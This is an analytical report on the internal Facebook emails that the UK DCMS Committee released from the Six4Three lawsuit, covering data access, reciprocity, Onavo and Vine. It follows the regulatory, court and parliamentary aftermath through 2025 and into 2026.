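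Three weeks later he was unsure that any model would bring in enough money. He was warming to the idea of "locking down some parts of platform", including friends' data, and thought developers would have little reason to pay unless Facebook limited something. He doubted that leaks between developers were much of a strategic risk, because he could not think of one that had caused a real problem. The committee pointed out that Cambridge Analytica later obtained its data through such a leak.

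By 19 November, about six weeks after proposing the ten-cent fee, Zuckerberg had dropped it as a general charge. He now favoured giving developers "access to app friends for no charge", meaning friends who used the same app. He still expected to charge the heaviest users of the API, and said none of this was final.

The emails about Neko, Facebook's internal name for adverts that encouraged people to install mobile apps, are harder for the company to explain away. On 18 September 2013 Papamiltiadis drafted points for a talk the next day. He wrote that Facebook should identify apps with which it did not want to share data, tell those that bought no Neko adverts that they would lose their permissions, and tell the rest to "spend on NEKO $250k a year to maintain access to the data". Two weeks earlier he had commented that removing full friend lists looked like "an indirect way to drive NEKO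 adoption".

In February the committee said the link between revenue and access was "set in stone" by that autumn. The email does not show this. It describes a plan for a particular group of apps, and none of the extracts in Collins's note shows Facebook making the demand to a developer or a developer paying to keep its access.

Some of the emails concern a real customer, the Royal Bank of Canada, which wanted to let people send each other money through its app. The feature needed access to users' friends who did not use the app. Before deciding what to do, Monga's colleague asked who had approved the whitelisting and whether any advertising budget was tied to it. Monga said there was, for what he believed would be "one of the biggest neko campaigns ever run in Canada". She put the matter on hold, and in October staff were arranging an agreement. Facebook was evidently taking advertising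 into account, but the emails do not show that advertising decided the outcome.

Facebook replied that it had explored several business models and "ultimately settled" on one in which developers did not have to buy adverts to use its APIs. Allan had told the MPs that buying mobile adverts was never a condition of access to friends' data. When Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, a Canadian MP, asked whether developers who bought them got different treatment, Allan was less certain and said he would have to look into it. Facebook's written reply denied that developers had to buy adverts, but did not rule out better treatment for those who did.

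The documents also point to possible advantages other than money. TechGraph, carrying the Reuters story, reported that in 2014 Facebook labelled about 100 apps as friends of "Mark" or "Sheryl" (Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer). In March 2015 Facebook wanted to use the name "Moments", which Tinder had protected. Collins said Facebook gave Tinder "full friends data access" in return for the name. In the emails, when asked about compensation, Papamiltiadis reminded Tinder of the two new APIs and said Facebook had provided value "far greater than this trademark". This was plainly bargaining, but the extracts do not show what data the APIs supplied.

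### Reciprocity

Facebook used the term "reciprocity" for requiring apps that took its data to let users send similar data back. Mike Vernal, a Facebook vice-president, explained in October 2012 that a music app that read people's listening history would have to let users publish theirs to Facebook. Zuckerberg gave the commercial reason in his November email, writing that an app might benefit the world but was "not good for us" unless its users also posted their content to Facebook. Sandberg replied that this was "the heart of why" she liked the idea.

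At the hearing, Collins had described the policy as "You give us all your data and we'll give you all ours". Allan denied this and gave the example of an app that puts Christmas decorations on photos, which would have to let users post the result to Facebook. The emails support Allan on this point. Zuckerberg wanted apps to give users a "prominent option" to share, so users would decide, although he wanted the option to cover nearly all their social content in the app.

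Facebook replied by quoting its 2013 policy, which required developers to let people share back to Facebook. Reciprocity had become a written rule, unlike the ten-cent fee, but Vernal expected to enforce it selectively, paying closest attention to "strategic partners".

### Android call logs and Onavo

Collins claimed that Facebook planned to make it as hard as possible for Android users to know that an update would let the company collect records of their calls and texts. In the emails, from February 2015, product manager Michael LeBeau called the update "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective". It would trigger Android's permission screen, and Facebook would then ask users inside the app whether they wanted to upload their history. His colleague Yul Kwon replied that if Facebook requested only the call log, it could perhaps upgrade users "without subjecting them to an Android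 permissions dialog at all".

Facebook said this "was not a discussion about avoiding asking people for permission", because users still had to opt in within Messenger. Collins's summary left out the opt-in, which appears in the email he quoted. But Kwon clearly saw an advantage in avoiding one of the two requests, and the other may have been easy to miss. Gizmodo's *How Facebook schemed against its users* said it asked for call and text history in tiny grey type. Facebook said it collected the records through Messenger and Facebook Lite, and never introduced the feature in its main app.

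The Onavo exhibits are slides from March and April 2013. Onavo, an Israeli company that Facebook bought that year, made an app that promised to protect people's internet connections. The slides used Onavo's data to compare the popularity of apps such as Vine, Twitter, Path and Tumblr. Collins said Facebook used this information to decide which companies to buy and which to treat as threats, "apparently" without users' knowledge. Facebook replied that Onavo told people, before they downloaded the app and again on its first screen, what it collected. The committee also found a disclosure behind a "Read More" button in the App Store. Customers could have learned this, but few people who install a privacy app would expect it to report on their habits to Facebook.

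### Vine and Zuckerberg's answer

Collins's last issue was Facebook's treatment of competitors. The main exhibit is an email exchange about Vine, the short-video app Twitter launched on 24 January 2013. Fortune's *Facebook Wielded User Data to Reward and Punish Rivals, Emails Show* (2018) explains that Vine used a Facebook tool to help people find their friends. On the day of the launch, Justin Osofsky, a senior Facebook executive, wrote that Facebook would shut off this access unless anyone objected, and that he had prepared a response for the press. Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it."

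Facebook did not dispute this. It said it had long restricted apps that copied its core functions, as other technology companies did, and announced that it was dropping the "out-of-date" policy. Eight days earlier, Allan had told the MPs he was not aware of Facebook ever targeting a developer to close it down and take over its business. He had been asked a narrower question than the Vine case raised, but he did not mention the policy in his answer.

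Collins overstated the effect of denying apps data when he said it had led to a business's failure. Twitter did not announce Vine's closure until October 2016, nearly four years after Facebook cut off the app's access to data, and the committee gave Vine's failure to attract more users as only part of the reason. The cut-off may have slowed Vine's growth, but the email cannot show by how much.

Zuckerberg had refused to appear before the committee, but he responded on his Facebook page within four hours of the December release. He wrote that the emails were "only part of our discussions" and that Facebook had changed its platform to stop "abusive apps", such as the quiz that supplied Cambridge Analytica with data. He added that some of the developers of "sketchy apps" had then sued. That description fits Pikinis well enough but not Vine, whose access Facebook cut off fifteen months before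 announcing the 2014 change.

An exchange the committee cited in February is also hard to reconcile with his explanation. Staff had sorted more than 40,000 apps by whether removing their access might cause bad press or disrupt a business, whether they had strategic value to Facebook, and whether they competed with it. Sam Lessin, an executive in the discussion, wanted to remove access from every lifestyle app "because we are ultimately competitive with all of them". Lessin's stated reason applied to the whole category, whether or not an app had misused anyone's data. Facebook may have had privacy discussions elsewhere that Six4Three had no reason to include in its court filing.

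## What followed in the courts, regulators and Parliament, 2019 to 2026

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee released its final report in February 2019, along with the second batch of emails. The report went much further than Collins's December note. The committee wrote that it was "evident that Facebook intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws", and that companies like Facebook should not be allowed to behave like "digital gangsters".

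### The committee's verdict

A select committee can give the House its opinion and make recommendations, but only courts, or regulators whose decisions the company can challenge, can find that a company has broken the law. The committee did not name the privacy or competition laws it had in mind, or say which country's they were. Straight after its finding, it called on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, to investigate in detail. It also asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to investigate whether Facebook had engaged in anti-competitive practices, even though its own finding had treated the answer as evident.

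The committee relied on three practices it saw in the Six4Three documents: overriding users' privacy settings to give data to some developers, charging some developers high advertising prices in exchange for data, and denying others data until they lost their businesses. From these practices it also drew the narrower conclusion that Facebook had "at the very least" violated its settlement with the FTC.

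The privacy part of this was better supported, mostly by Soltani's testimony about apps that ignored users' settings. But Soltani also advised the committee on its paragraphs about the FTC, for which it thanked him in a footnote, so he helped with the passages that relied on his own evidence. The committee also wrote that the FTC's 2011 complaint had "ruled against Facebook", but a complaint contains allegations, and Facebook settled that one before any court ruled on it.

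The competition part was weaker. Cutting off a rival isn't automatically illegal, and a case of this kind normally requires proof that the company dominates a defined market. The committee described Facebook's treatment of Vine and other apps but did not define a market or work out Facebook's share of one.

Some of the committee's other inferences were also weak. It had asked Facebook for one example of a business excluded for serious data breaches, and Facebook gave none. That counts against Zuckerberg's claim that the 2014 change was aimed at abusive apps. The committee then argued that Facebook worked with such apps as part of its business model, and that this explained why it had hired Joseph Chancellor, a co-founder of the company whose quiz supplied data to Cambridge Analytica. Hiring one researcher is weak evidence of a company-wide policy, although Facebook never properly explained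 the decision.

The committee's treatment of Six4Three was also in tension with its criticism of Facebook. It condemned Facebook for letting unknown developers read the data of users' friends, but listed Six4Three among the victims because Facebook had cut off its access to that data. A regulator concerned about that access would probably have wanted Six4Three's app, Pikinis, shut down sooner.

Facebook's UK public policy manager, Karim Palant, said the company was open to "meaningful regulation" and supported the committee's call to reform electoral law. He said Facebook was not the same company it had been a year earlier.

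The government replied to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 9 May 2019. The committee announced in its headline that ministers had accepted most of its recommendations on social media regulation. They had, but they did not take up the finding against Facebook. According to SCL's *Government publishes response to Committee report on Disinformation* (2019), the government rejected the call for an investigation into Facebook's privacy and competition practices. The law firm Wiggin said the response "failed to address" the call. The government said that the CMA decides which competition cases to pursue, so ministers could not order one. Ministers did write to the CMA to encourage it to look at digital advertising, and they agreed that the market needed an audit.

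### Regulators and the documents

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee said that since publication the documents had "clearly been available to regulators", including the ICO and the FTC, and it hoped they would also help the Irish data protection commissioner. It did not say that regulators had used them. Regulators can also demand records directly from a company, so one that raises a subject found in the Six4Three emails may well have learned about it elsewhere.

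The seizure could not have influenced the ICO's decision to fine Facebook £500,000 over Cambridge Analytica in October 2018, a month before Kramer copied the files. It also could not have prompted the FTC's new investigation of Facebook, which opened in March 2018.

That investigation ended on 24 July 2019, when the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion and accept new controls on how it handled privacy, to settle claims that it had broken the order arising from the 2011 settlement. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Facebook had private arrangements with dozens of "whitelisted developers" who could still collect data about users' friends after April 2015, in some cases until June 2018. This allegation closely resembled Collins's first claim but was broader than anything in the emails he had quoted. It makes his claim of continued access considerably more believable, but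 Facebook settled without admitting the allegations, so no court tested them.

The CMA opened a market study of online platforms and digital advertising in July 2019 and completed it a year later. It concluded that Facebook had significant market power in social media and display advertising, and it examined how the company controlled access to its APIs. The study covered much of what the committee had asked for. A market study does not decide whether a company has broken competition law, so the CMA made no ruling on that.

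The American competition case came closest to testing the emails about rivals. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Most of the case concerned Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but the FTC also challenged the conditions the company had placed on API access, citing Vine as an example.

Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's claims about API access twice. In June 2021 he dismissed the first complaint. He held that even a monopolist may generally refuse to deal with its competitors, and that the specific cut-offs the FTC described had happened in 2013, too long ago to justify an injunction. The FTC filed an amended complaint, and in January 2022 Boasberg allowed the claims about Instagram and WhatsApp to continue but not those about API access, because Facebook had abandoned the policy in 2018 and had last enforced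 it even earlier.

On the day the committee published the Vine email, Facebook had announced that it was dropping the policy. Publication may therefore have helped to end the policy, which would have made it harder for the FTC to sue over it. This possibility deserves little weight, because the 2013 dates were already a serious problem for the FTC.

Boasberg ruled for Meta on the rest of the case on 18 November 2025, after a trial. He held that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently had a monopoly, given competition from apps such as TikTok and YouTube. He did not rule on Facebook's treatment of Vine, which was no longer part of the case by the trial. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

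### The larger leak

An anonymous source sent Duncan Campbell, a British investigative journalist, a much larger set of the lawsuit's documents than the committee had published, and he shared them with other news organisations. NBC News reported on about 4,000 pages in April 2019. On 6 November 2019 it published nearly 7,000 pages, including about 4,000 pages of internal Facebook communications, mostly from 2011 to 2015.

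NBC's reporters concluded that Facebook had considered for years whether to sell access to data and had decided against it, but had favoured developers who spent money on Facebook, shared valuable data with it or were friends of Zuckerberg. Facebook replied that Six4Three had cherry-picked the documents. That was still a reasonable objection to the larger set, which also came from the files of a lawsuit against the company. But readers could now see many of the discussions around the emails Collins had quoted.

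### Sanctions and the first two appeals

In California, Judge Swope had ordered a forensic examination at the hearing of 30 November 2018, but Facebook wanted more. The California Court of Appeal recorded that by 2020 Six4Three faced requests for "terminating and monetary sanctions" and continuing threats of contempt. A terminating sanction ends a case against the party that misbehaved, so Six4Three could have lost its lawsuit because of the handover in London.

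The appeal judges were reviewing an order that sealed and struck Six4Three's exhibits. Six4Three argued that the order had put it in an impossible position with British and American lawmakers. The US House Judiciary Committee had written in September 2019 to ask for all the documents that Facebook had produced in the case. The judges pointed out that this letter was only a request, which Six4Three could refuse without legal consequences. Kramer had already complied with the British demand, so they saw no need to consider whether the parliamentary committee had jurisdiction over him or could have punished him.

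The appeal judges dismissed Six4Three's appeal against the sealing order in April 2020. Six4Three had its own copies of every sealed document and could use them in the lawsuit, so the order had not harmed it. The public might have had a better argument, but none of the media organisations that had asked for the documents joined the appeal. On whether the disclosure broke the protective order, the judges wrote only that "Either Six4Three has violated that order or it has not", and left the question to the trial court.

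The lawsuit ended on other grounds. The appeal judges who reviewed it in 2025 did not mention London, and none of the orders they upheld imposed a sanction for the disclosure. Goldman's *Section 230 Protects Facebook’s Decision to Cut Off Sketchy App’s API Access* describes the material as "impermissibly shared", but that is a legal commentator's opinion.

An earlier appeal had mattered more to the outcome. In September 2019 the California Court of Appeal agreed that the trial judge could reject Facebook's anti-SLAPP motion because it was filed late. But it told him to reconsider the motion by Zuckerberg and the other executives, which he had granted only because Six4Three's reply was too long. If the executives won again, the appeal court added, the trial court could also reconsider Facebook's motion.

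On 20 June 2022 the trial court granted the executives' motion on its merits, then reconsidered Facebook's motion and granted that too. Six4Three had now lost all its claims without a trial, seven years after it sued.

### The judgment of March 2025

Six4Three appealed again, and on 12 March 2025 the California Court of Appeal upheld the 2022 orders. Six4Three first argued that the trial court should not have heard Facebook's late motion. The appeal judges disagreed because the executives had filed on time and had already defeated nearly identical claims.

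Six4Three then argued that the anti-SLAPP law did not apply. The law does not protect certain factual statements that businesses make about their own products to win customers, and Six4Three said its claims arose from Facebook's promises of access to data. Six4Three had always described a "bait-and-switch", and the judges found that its alleged losses came entirely from the switch, when Facebook withdrew the data. They found that Facebook's earlier descriptions of its platform had been accurate, since Six4Three had used the access to build Pikinis. They added that a promise about the future is not a statement of fact.

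So Six4Three had to show that it would probably win, and most of its claims failed because of Section 230, part of a 1996 US law. Under it, an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It is best known for preventing people from suing Facebook over another user's post, but it also covers decisions to remove material, since choosing what to withdraw is part of what a publisher does.

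The judges applied it in three steps:

1. Facebook had to be an interactive computer service, which nobody disputed.
2. The claims had to treat Facebook as a publisher. The judges held that they did, because each one attacked its decision to stop developers from reading users' content, which the trial court had called "akin to the act of de-publishing". They compared the case with one in which Facebook had blocked a Sikh group's page in India. The group had wanted a court to restore access to its page, much as Six4Three wanted an order restoring developers' access to data.
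3. The content had to come from someone else. It did, because Pikinis searched photos that Facebook's users had posted.

Six4Three thought it inconsistent to treat Facebook as the speaker when it promised access and as a publisher when it withdrew it. The judges replied that the two treatments matched Six4Three's own account, in which Facebook first made a promise and later restricted content.

The third step is easier to accept for Pikinis than for some other apps, because Pikinis was useless without photos, which Facebook had not created. In its later *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Six4Three argued that Facebook itself created the lists of friends that its APIs supplied. That is a serious argument for an app that, like Lyft's, needed only to know who a user's friends were.

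Section 230 did not block the claim for breach of contract, because a duty Facebook took on by contract does not come from its role as a publisher. Goldman noted that other California appeal courts had disagreed on this point, and that the judges had not explained why they departed from those decisions.

It made no difference to the result. Six4Three relied on a phrase in the 2012 terms that gave developers "all rights necessary to use" the data and software tools they received from Facebook. It read this as a promise of permanent access. But the same section also said "We can limit your access to data", and the judges read the two together. Facebook had also replaced the terms in January 2015, three months before it cut Six4Three off, and the new version left out the phrase Six4Three relied on.

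These grounds explain why the judges wrote so little about the emails. At this stage of an anti-SLAPP motion, judges do not weigh the credibility of evidence and accept the plaintiff's as true. Even if Six4Three had proved that Zuckerberg made the change purely to hurt competitors, Section 230 would still have barred most of its claims. The judges did not decide why Facebook restricted the data, whether it traded access for advertising or whether it lied about privacy. They also did not decide whether the trial judge had been right to strike 182 exhibits in 2018. The appeal court had said in 2020 that Six4Three could raise this in a later appeal if it affected the outcome, but Six4Three did not include it among its five arguments in 2025.

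Six4Three also had to pay the defendants' legal fees, which are recoverable by defendants who win an anti-SLAPP motion. Facebook and the executives asked for $2.9 million for more than 5,000 hours of work, while Six4Three proposed about $357,000. The trial court awarded $683,417.50, and the appeal judges upheld it. Part of the award was for work Facebook did to keep its documents sealed after thousands of pages of them were already publicly available online.

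The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 11 June 2025. Six4Three then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether Section 230 protects a platform's "own conduct, speech, and product design choices". The company said American courts were giving conflicting answers, and cited a 2022 statement by Justice Clarence Thomas, who had doubted that the law should protect Facebook from liability for its own acts. It also repeated its account of the emails, saying that Facebook had lied to developers for years while planning to reserve its APIs for companies that offered it something in return.

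Facebook filed a *Waiver* (2025) of its right to respond to the petition, number 25-286, on 13 October. The Supreme Court of the United States refused the petition on 10 November in a one-sentence entry in its *Journal* (2025). The refusal left the California judgment in place but was not a ruling that the judgment was correct. The court refuses most petitions, and it gave no reasons for refusing this one.

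### Cummings and the power to compel witnesses

Obtaining the documents had made the Commons' powers look stronger than they were. The case of Dominic Cummings, which the House had referred to the Privileges Committee in June 2018, better showed what happened when a witness refused to comply.

On 27 March 2019, the Privileges Committee reported that Cummings had committed two contempts, one by refusing the DCMS Committee's order and another by refusing the House's. Kramer had feared a formal finding of this kind, but the Privileges Committee recommended only that the House admonish Cummings. The House did so a few days later, without requiring him to attend. His case had taken nine months and ended in a written reprimand. Kramer had given up confidential documents within three days to avoid the same process.

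To make committees' orders enforceable, the Privileges Committee proposed in May 2021 that Parliament make it a crime to disobey a committee's summons, or its order to produce documents, without a reasonable excuse. The ordinary courts would try the case and could impose a fine or up to two years in prison. After consulting on the plan, the committee reaffirmed the proposal in June 2022.

The main argument for the proposal is that witnesses who refused a committee's order would know what penalty they faced, because the law would set it, and could defend themselves before a judge rather than the politicians who gave the order. The main objection is that judges would have to consider whether a committee had acted properly, which is the kind of question that parliamentary privilege keeps out of court. Some MPs would probably prefer to keep the current weak power if a stronger one had to be supervised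 by judges.

Under the change, someone in Kramer's position could argue that an American court order was a reasonable excuse, and a British judge would have to rule on that argument. If the judge rejected it, he would face a real threat of prison.

The plan needs an Act of Parliament, and Parliament had not passed one by the end of 2025. Select committees therefore entered 2026 with the same powers that Collins had used on Kramer, and it was still unclear what they could do to a witness who refused to cooperate.
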